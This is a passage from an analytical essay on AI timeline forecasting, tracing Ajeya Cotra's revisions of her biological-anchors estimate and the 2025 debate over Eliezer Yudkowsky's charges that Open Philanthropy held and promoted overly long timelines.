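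Slow revision alone can produce repeated moves in one direction. If new evidence justifies going from 15% to 50%, but a forecaster covers only half the remaining distance each time she publishes, her forecasts will be 15%, 32.5%, about 41% and about 46%. The first forecast could have been reasonable when she made it, and the bias would be in how slowly she revised it.

Cotra also described pressures towards shorter timelines. Most of her friends had accepted short timelines at a gut level, and she thought this helped many of them, herself included, to justify devoting their careers to AI risk. For two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have thought them too early. She thought she should be more curious about those researchers' and economists' objections.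 She also spent much more time picturing worlds in which AI moved quickly, partly because slower ones are harder to imagine and less gripping. If these pressures outweighed the ones towards longer timelines, her later forecasts are biased rather than her first.

Yudkowsky has a different social explanation. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he describes Open Philanthropy's staff as earnest people who let what funders and friends would approve of influence their timelines. He thinks ChatGPT then changed which opinions lowered people's status, so he counts only what they believed before it. But Cotra's move to 2040 came before ChatGPT, so that change can't explain it.

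It is also unclear whether her friends would have pushed her towards 2050. A commenter on the same post had asked eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 for their timelines. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, but half fell between 2034 and 2035, and the middle one was 2034. The commenter had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra's report predicted.

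Outside forecasters made larger errors in the same direction. Cotra predicted a $1 billion training run in 2025. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on Yudkowsky's post recalled that superforecasters in 2022 had expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Yudkowsky replied that the superforecasters might have picked up what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. He said Open Philanthropy had run a contest inviting challenges to its views and given all the prize money to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. This could explain some caution about dates, but it doesn't easily explain a spending forecast far below the one Open Philanthropy had already published. A simpler explanation is that almost everyone underestimated the boom.

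### What a critic earns for getting the direction right

In December 2025 Yudkowsky summarised his 2021 essay as telling Cotra that neither of them knew the date, but that if she insisted on a direction, "fine your timelines are too long". He considers the essay clearly correct in retrospect.

He never attached a probability to the direction. Suppose he was 90% confident that better information would make Cotra's date earlier, while a person with no insight would have given an even chance. Her move then favours the hypothesis that he had insight by a ratio of

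0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

A reader who started out 50% confident that he did would now be 64% confident. If she had moved later, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the reader's confidence would have dropped to 17%. Because a coin toss picks the right direction half the time, a correct call can at most double the odds.

Even a factor of 1.8 may be too high, because Karnofsky had also thought the report's forecast was more likely to be too late than too early. Compared with someone who gave "earlier" a 65% chance, the factor for Yudkowsky's prediction is only about 1.4. Cotra's later revisions add some evidence, but each adds less than another full factor because they partly reflect the same fast progress. Her revisions are also only a proxy for the date of TAI, which nobody knows yet.

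The ratio is also the same for everyone who made the same prediction with the same confidence, whatever their reasons. Kokotajlo also expected an earlier date, but he reached it using the framework that Yudkowsky thought worthless. Cotra's move to 2040 therefore doesn't show which of them had the better argument, and it doesn't test Yudkowsky's claims about the brain's compute or the need for new methods.

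A forecaster who names a date stands to gain or lose more. Cotra's 2020 model gave TAI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. If it arrives by then, someone who gave it 50% will have assigned about six times as much probability as she did to what happened. If it doesn't, they will have assigned a little over half as much. Yudkowsky's critics in the thread argued that he had in effect made forecasts like this. They cited his even-odds bet with Caplan and a December 2022 tweet. In the tweet, he guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI and that AGI would take surprisingly long, meaning that a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. One critic generously read this as a median of late 2028.

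## Did the revisions concede anything to Yudkowsky?

By 2026 Cotra and Karnofsky both expected powerful AI much sooner than they had in 2021, as Yudkowsky had said they should. That change counts as a concession to him only if they also accepted one of his reasons or gave up the method he attacked. He had made four main claims in his essay: that 2050 was too late an estimate, that biology is no guide to the date, that AGI would come from methods nobody had yet invented, and that nobody can foresee when it will arrive.

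### Whom Cotra credited for the earlier date

In her August 2022 post, Cotra thanked people by name for three of her seven reasons for expecting TAI sooner. Shulman and Christiano had discussed the lower bar for TAI with her. Shulman and Kokotajlo had discussed how a model might get by with quick feedback during training. Shulman had also pointed out that progress should respond to investment, and Davidson had researched how. She did not name Yudkowsky or his essay when she explained the changes, although he had published it eight months earlier.

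That silence doesn't prove Yudkowsky had no influence. Cotra knew his views at first hand, because she had taken part in a written discussion of AGI forecasting with him and Christiano in September 2021. She twice thanked unnamed "others", who could have included him. She also said people had constantly told her that her dates were too late, and he was presumably one of them.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim credit either. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he wrote that his critique had "roughly zero impact or effect on OpenPhil". He said he had predicted this and so had made no further effort to change the organisation's views. He also called himself an outsider who had not engaged much with OpenPhil, so he could have missed some influence.

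Yudkowsky argued for an earlier date because knowledge accumulates and keeps lowering the compute that AGI requires. Cotra came closest to this argument when she predicted that algorithms would improve faster as companies spent more on research. She based that prediction on Shulman's point about investment, and she expected the improvement to be gradual. Karnofsky already thought in August 2021 that the report's date was more likely to be too late than too early, so he did not need Yudkowsky to persuade him of that.

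### The method survived the first revision

Cotra kept the anchors in 2022, which she would not have done if she had accepted that the brain's compute is almost no evidence about an AI's. For her new GPT-N anchor, she took the length of the feedback loop from language models but still took the size of the model from the brain. Without the brain as a reference, she would have had no reason to put the requirement near 10³⁰ FLOP rather than a thousand times lower.

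Karnofsky also stood by the method, defending it in his December 2021 *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Three months later he was still recommending it to the economist Tyler Cowen, who published the correspondence on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). Karnofsky compared the subject to climate science, where experts argue intricately about numbers that nobody can reasonably estimate, but outsiders would be wrong to dismiss the broad conclusions for that reason. He thought a newcomer should start with the broad picture rather than the exchange between Yudkowsky, Cotra, Alexander and himself.

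Karnofsky did accept many criticisms of the method, but he did so on 18 November 2021, about two weeks before Yudkowsky's essay came out.

Cotra's later forecasts are harder to classify because they start from GPT generations, time horizons and revenue rather than the brain. She may have come to agree with Yudkowsky, or she may have used the brain only because better evidence did not exist yet. No AI system could do a day's programming in 2020, but by 2026 METR was measuring systems that could. Cotra does not seem to have said that the comparison with the brain was worthless.

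Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, removed biology from Cotra's calculation but kept the rest. *q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026) describes the group's original model, which forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would require, then estimated when developers would have that much, as Cotra had. Yudkowsky's criticism applied to this method too, since he thought nobody could know how much compute was required.

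### A defender who granted more than Cotra did

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had summarised Cotra's report when it came out, came closer to conceding the point about biology. Replying to Yudkowsky in December 2025, he called forecasts of this kind the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others people have tried. He also said the argument behind them was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense".

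What worried him, and he thought Yudkowsky too, was the assumption that the gap between natural and human designs is roughly the same in different fields at any given time. Cotra needs something like this to get from the brain to a computer program, and *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* gives Shah's view that the support for it was small and fragile, chiefly one eight-page document. He set out what would make him trust it more:

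- a clear rule for which measurements to compare, so that nobody can choose convenient ones;
- more pairs of natural and artificial designs;
- the same comparison for human designs from 1950 or 2000, to see whether the gap was as uniform then;
- a reason for matching the size of the brain to the size of a neural network, rather than the computation used to train each of them.

He did not blame Open Philanthropy for leaving this undone. It would have taken a lot of work from people who had better things to do, and he thought Davidson's research was more important.

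Another commenter asked Shah whether it is a mistake to rely heavily on a crazy argument even if it is the best one available. Good arguments for AGI around 2050 should exist if that date is right, but bad ones will exist whatever the true date. If an argument of this quality is 1.2 times as likely to turn up when the date is right, someone who gave that date a 30% chance should move only to 34%.

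Shah replied that he had used "crazy" loosely and that he gave the framework a medium probability of being a good way to think about the subject. He thought that someone who starts with almost no information can reasonably change their view a lot in response to one weak argument, and may have to act on it because doing nothing is also a decision. But he listed adopting the resulting distribution directly as one of the likely mistakes. Cotra came close to doing this in 2020, when she treated her model's output as roughly her own view, although she had also looked at other arguments.

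### Greater reliance on current techniques

The revisions moved away from Yudkowsky on the question of new methods. Cotra wrote in 2022 that TAI would quite likely look like AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, or RETRO, a language model that looks up relevant text, both of which already existed.

Cotra also listed claims, common among people with short timelines, that she still rejected. One was that AI would suddenly become far more general when somebody stumbled on "a deep core of intelligence", an idea associated with Yudkowsky and MIRI. She did not think automating AI research would depend on such a discovery, since she expected coding models to take over the work piece by piece. A commenter distinguished between discovering a new core of intelligence and gradually improving the ones researchers already have, and her forecast required only gradual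 improvement.

She did not expect transformative AI to be cheap either, or to come from a small company. She gave roughly a 15% chance that a company worth less than 2% as much as the biggest technology firms would train it, though she thought it much more likely that a small laboratory would grow enormous first. She also doubted that there would be a definite point of no return. She expected changing course to become steadily harder, but thought drastic options such as shutting down every data centre would still be available late on.

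By November 2023 she saw language models as the default route to transformative AI, whereas Yudkowsky doubted that scaling up ChatGPT would be enough. She had therefore moved closer to him on when transformative AI would arrive, but further from him on how people would build it.

Karnofsky had been more open to the possibility of new methods, though this was also before the essay. He had written on his blog, Cold Takes, that a breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could produce human-level AI sooner, without the massive trial and error that Cotra's estimate assumed.

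### Dates, and how seriously to take them

Yudkowsky wanted forecasters to stop giving medians. Cotra gave a new one in 2022, with a narrower distribution around it, and by 2026 she was publishing probabilities on topics including revenue and birthday parties. Karnofsky has given fewer numbers, but in December 2025 he too offered a date. Neither accepted that the timing is unknowable.

Cotra said things in 2022 that Yudkowsky might have agreed with. She called putting numbers on timelines "a kind of insane and stressful exercise" and blamed much of the variation in people's numbers on "messy psychological stuff". The conclusion she trusted most was that there was a real possibility that AI would radically upend the world soon enough to matter for ordinary plans, and she attached no date to it.

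One commenter under the post said that Cotra, people at MIRI and forecasters on Metaculus gave very different arguments but tended to name similar years. All the arguments seemed weak to the commenter, who would not have found it particularly strange if AGI were one, ten or sixty years away. The commenter thought in-depth work on timelines was mainly useful for exposing disagreements about other things. Cotra agreed that this was the larger part of its value within her own community, but she still thought it worth showing outsiders that AI could come soon and that believing so was neither crazy nor science fiction. This is the nearest she came to Yudkowsky's position on timing, though she was agreeing about the purpose of forecasts rather than about whether anyone can make them.

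### AI that speeds up AI research

The best argument that Yudkowsky influenced the revisions concerns Cotra's most important reason for shortening her timelines in 2022. She had come to think that AI only had to automate AI research to be transformative, because faster research would soon produce AI that could do everything else. The mathematician I. J. Good described this kind of "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Yudkowsky made it a central theme of his early work at MIRI.

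A reader of Cotra's post asked whether people like Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, had been more right than they knew. Another commenter thought only part of Yudkowsky's view had aged well. In this commenter's summary, Yudkowsky saw the brain as an inefficient collection of specialised parts and imagined a program that quickly rewrites its own code in ways people cannot. The commenter preferred Moravec and Kurzweil's view, in which human intelligence owes most to language and culture, and AI speeds things up by adding to the number of minds that share them. Cotra's picture is closer to theirs, since she imagined AI systems joining a research field and gradually doing more of its work.

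Cotra could have gotten the idea from MIRI in several ways. Shulman, the only person she thanked for all three changes, had been a research fellow there. Muehlhauser had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2015. Cotra had also talked with Yudkowsky herself. But she already had a similar feedback loop in mind when she wrote the 2020 report, and in 2022 she only moved its start from science in general to AI research.

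Davidson had meanwhile built a quantitative model of the idea. A contributor who helped engineer the model recalled that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 at the latest. Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results. Yudkowsky's essay came out that December, which leaves little time for it to have inspired a working model. Alexander wrote that Cotra moved her forecast to 2040 partly because she had read Davidson's framework and found it convincing.

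The essay is also an unlikely source because Yudkowsky based his case there for an earlier date on human researchers, not AI, discovering methods that needed less computation. If he influenced Cotra, it was probably through his much older work, by way of people who had long since developed their own versions of it. Nobody has documented this influence, and all of them could have drawn on Good's idea directly.

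### What Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of

Yudkowsky posted his challenge on 20 December 2025. People kept asking him in private for a critique of effective altruism, the movement to which Open Philanthropy belonged, and he felt guilty about giving one that its targets had not had a chance to refute. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists generally, especially those in Oxford, expected AGI too late and underestimated the risk of AI destroying humanity. He thought they had reached these beliefs by invalid reasoning, based funding decisions on them, and promoted them publicly at the expense of saner ones.

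His examples were Cotra's median of 2050 and Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative and that views like these would determine MIRI's chances of getting a grant.

Yudkowsky asked for counterevidence from before ChatGPT's release showing either that people with a median timeline under 30 years, or a probability of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He would not count internal debate or forum posts by mid-level employees. Cotra's 2022 update shows how narrow this test is. She published it almost four months before ChatGPT, when her median was 18 years away, but in a forum post about her personal views.

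Yudkowsky also would not count public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared the people making them to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking steamship. While someone else shouts for the passengers to get to the lifeboats, the man announces that his expert analysis gives the ship a 10% chance of sinking within the next week.

### How people answered

The commenter titotal objected that nobody can yet know whether the timelines were bad, since AGI has not arrived. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Yudkowsky was right about the direction in which Open Philanthropy's beliefs differed from his own but overstated the case. He had seen the reports as earnest attempts to reason in public and was glad somebody was making them, though he found it "kinda" confounding that the writers worked for a big funder. Yudkowsky replied in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*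 that he also thought they were earnest, but that "there are higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error."

William MacAskill, a philosopher whom Yudkowsky had named as a typical Oxford effective altruist, said that his own views on timelines had been wrong in 2017 but that others should not be judged by them. He recalled that some leading researchers were then arguing for timelines of five years, and that many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, shared the results of the 2017 exercise, in which the middle forecast among eight people was his own, 2034. These replies count against the claim about Oxford, but they are weaker evidence about who controlled Open Philanthropy's money.

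Shah accepted part of the charge. He said that if he had to attribute beliefs to Open Philanthropy around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and about a 10% chance of ruin. But he denied that the organisation had set out to promote those beliefs. When he worked at a research centre it funded, someone from Open Philanthropy refused, to his frustration, to share their view on a question because they did not want grantees to adjust their opinions to match the funder's. Shah agreed that some communities had deferred to Open Philanthropy, but said this was mostly because of its reputation for good thinking, and that rationalists deferred to Yudkowsky in the same way.

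The fullest reply about grants came from a commenter whom Shah calls Buck, evidently Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He said that many Open Philanthropy staff had median timelines under 30 years and put the risk above 10%. More importantly, he said, they thought their work would do more good if AI came early, so they focused on that case however likely it was. He believed most AI safety funding went to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than Yudkowsky had alleged. As evidence he cited Karnofsky's 2016 post, which said that a chance above 10% of transformative AI within 20 years was an important reason Open Philanthropy prioritized AI.

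A simple example shows how a funder could hold Cotra's 2020 forecast and still act this way. Suppose TAI has a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, and a grant does ten times as much good if it does. The share of the grant's expected value that comes from the early case is

(0.15 × 10) / (0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 1) ≈ 64%.

The factor of ten is invented, but any factor above about six gives the early case more than half of the value. We can therefore infer little from a median of 2050 about where the money went.

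Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He said that when a funder tells researchers that AI is probably far off and probably safe, but offers to pay them to write papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. He thought this was partly because of who got funded and partly because researchers knew what their funder liked to hear. Buck asked whether this meant that his evidence about the grants was irrelevant to the original claim after all. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky had asked whether views like his had influenced funding, and when Buck offered evidence that they had, Yudkowsky responded with a different complaint about the quality of the work. But Buck acknowledged that he had backed up only some of his claims, and nobody in the exchange produced a breakdown of the grants.

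Other recollections supported Yudkowsky's suspicion that reputation mattered. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. Another commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI's researchers as cranks, and that Open Philanthropy worried about being associated with them. This commenter also recalled a grant report in which Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI between $0.5 million and $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. If these accounts are right, some people in Open Philanthropy's circle held shorter timelines than its public reports suggested. That would answer the charge about beliefs but strengthen the one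 about publicity.

Karnofsky's reply was mostly about what he had believed. Others quoted his August 2022 statement that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Yudkowsky did not think this was helpful to say on a sinking ship. Another participant first dismissed the statement as too late to count, but accepted it as reasonably good evidence after learning that it came before ChatGPT.

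Davidson's report was a harder case because it came out two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic might say that Open Philanthropy had held it back until short timelines became respectable. Shah replied that a big, broken organisation could not have noticed the change in opinion, revised its strategy, found the suppressed report and polished it for publication in two months. The contributor who dated the model to 2021 added that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT.

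### The forecasting tournament

Yudkowsky also suspected that Open Philanthropy's preferences had affected people outside the organization. He said that a funder could hire supposed superforecasters and "get back 1% probability on AI IMO gold by 2025" (a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad). AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

A commenter who assumed that he meant the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament looked up its results and found that the superforecasters had given at least 5%. The commenter also compared two earlier forecasts: Christiano, whose view was probably close to Open Philanthropy's, had said 8%, and Yudkowsky had said 16%. Forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy should therefore have raised their estimates towards 8%. Yudkowsky did give a number on this question, and it was twice Christiano's for something that then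 happened. The commenter added that Open Philanthropy's advisers had made unusually good returns by investing on the assumption that AI would progress faster than markets expected.

When Open Philanthropy announced the winners of its worldview contest, it said it had provided no funding specifically for the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In December 2022 it recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research. The organisers could have hoped for that money during the tournament, so the dates don't rule out Yudkowsky's explanation, but Open Philanthropy had not hired the forecasters. It also warned readers not to treat the winning entries as its settled view of which research was most promising.

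### Yudkowsky's own hints about dates

One commenter doubted that Cotra's forecast had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had never published an official forecast, but in 2017 he bet Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In a December 2022 tweet, he gave a child "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which the child would start in about September 2028. Both remarks were partly jokes, and Yudkowsky had said that the bet wasn't very serious. The commenter still took 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's median, because he thought someone who only jokes about dates should face the same scrutiny as someone who writes a hundred-page report.

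To compare the two, the commenter chose a demanding milestone, an AI that could kill all humans and then run the economy without major disruption. Cotra's 2020 view might have implied about 2056 for this. The commenter judged that Yudkowsky would come out ahead if such an AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra if it arrives later. Counted from 2020, 2029 and 2056 are 9 and 36 years away, and their geometric mean is

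√(9 × 36) = 18 years,

or 2038, so 2037 is a reasonable dividing line. The commenter gave a 55% chance of an earlier arrival, which put Yudkowsky only slightly ahead.

A second reader objected to talk of rewards, because whether Yudkowsky predicted 2028 to 2030 is a question of fact, and believing either answer doesn't reward or punish him. The evidence that he made a firm prediction is weak, since "a fair chance" could mean 30% or 70%, and he may have offered Caplan the bet to make a point.

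Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. Someone suggested that, instead of telling Cotra her dates were too late, he could have said only that if AGI does come late, it won't be for the reasons in her report. That would have rejected her argument without implying any date. Yudkowsky thought that a forecaster who offers her best estimate and is told it is invalid can fairly demand to know whether it is too early or too late.

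The first commenter also complained that Yudkowsky attacked late dates much more often than early ones. Several prominent forecasts had pointed to 2027, including *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others. If those prove much too early, Cotra deserves some credit for pushing against them. Yudkowsky said that he had disliked the title *AI 2027*, which he thought would damage its writers' credibility when 2027 came, but had not expected a complaint to have any effect. He had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". Kokotajlo replied that his team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had asked. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he may have made a mistake.

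### Did the intuition come first?

Kokotajlo's work is an awkward case for Yudkowsky, because Kokotajlo reached an early date with the method Yudkowsky rejects. A commenter remembered Kokotajlo saying in a 2022 talk that he stood on Cotra's shoulders, and Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw it that way. He had once compared her framework to climate scientists' models and argued that everyone's timelines should come from some variation of it. Another commenter told him that his later models plainly did not build on hers and that he was giving her too much credit.

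Yudkowsky did not treat the early date as a point in the method's favour. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* he wrote that he could not imagine building anything sound on the method, and that an argument for short timelines that used it would probably be invalid as well. This is consistent with his original position, and shows that he too distinguishes agreeing on a date from agreeing on the reason for it. He said he would not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled Cotra's estimate as obviously wrong but possibly useful to somebody later.

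Yudkowsky also asked why Kokotajlo did not simply "admit that the intuition comes first". Kokotajlo thought that working with Cotra's spreadsheet had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He readily agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. He considered this part of what models are for, because a model helps him state, refine and sometimes change his intuitions. He promised to say so more loudly in future.

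Another participant defended the framework by comparing it with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors. Frank Drake's original inputs gave between a thousand and a hundred million civilisations, and astronomers have found none, but the commenter could see no error in the equation. Cotra's formula could likewise be sound even if her inputs were bad. The comparison also helps Yudkowsky, because an equation whose answers differ by a factor of 100,000 provides very little information until somebody measures the inputs. Researchers have since measured some of Cotra's inputs, including the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and Astral Codex Ten identifies her estimate of that growth as her main error. Nobody has measured how much compute a transformative model needs, which Kokotajlo considered the decisive input.

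Yudkowsky's question applies to Cotra too. A reader of Alexander's 2026 review pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update made about five changes that brought the date closer, and that none was a straightforward increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. The reader could not show that Cotra had social motives, because the list could have come either from someone who already felt that 2040 was right or from someone whose advisers had persuaded her of several separate points. Cotra also included changes that made the date later, which she would not have needed if she were working backwards from 2040.
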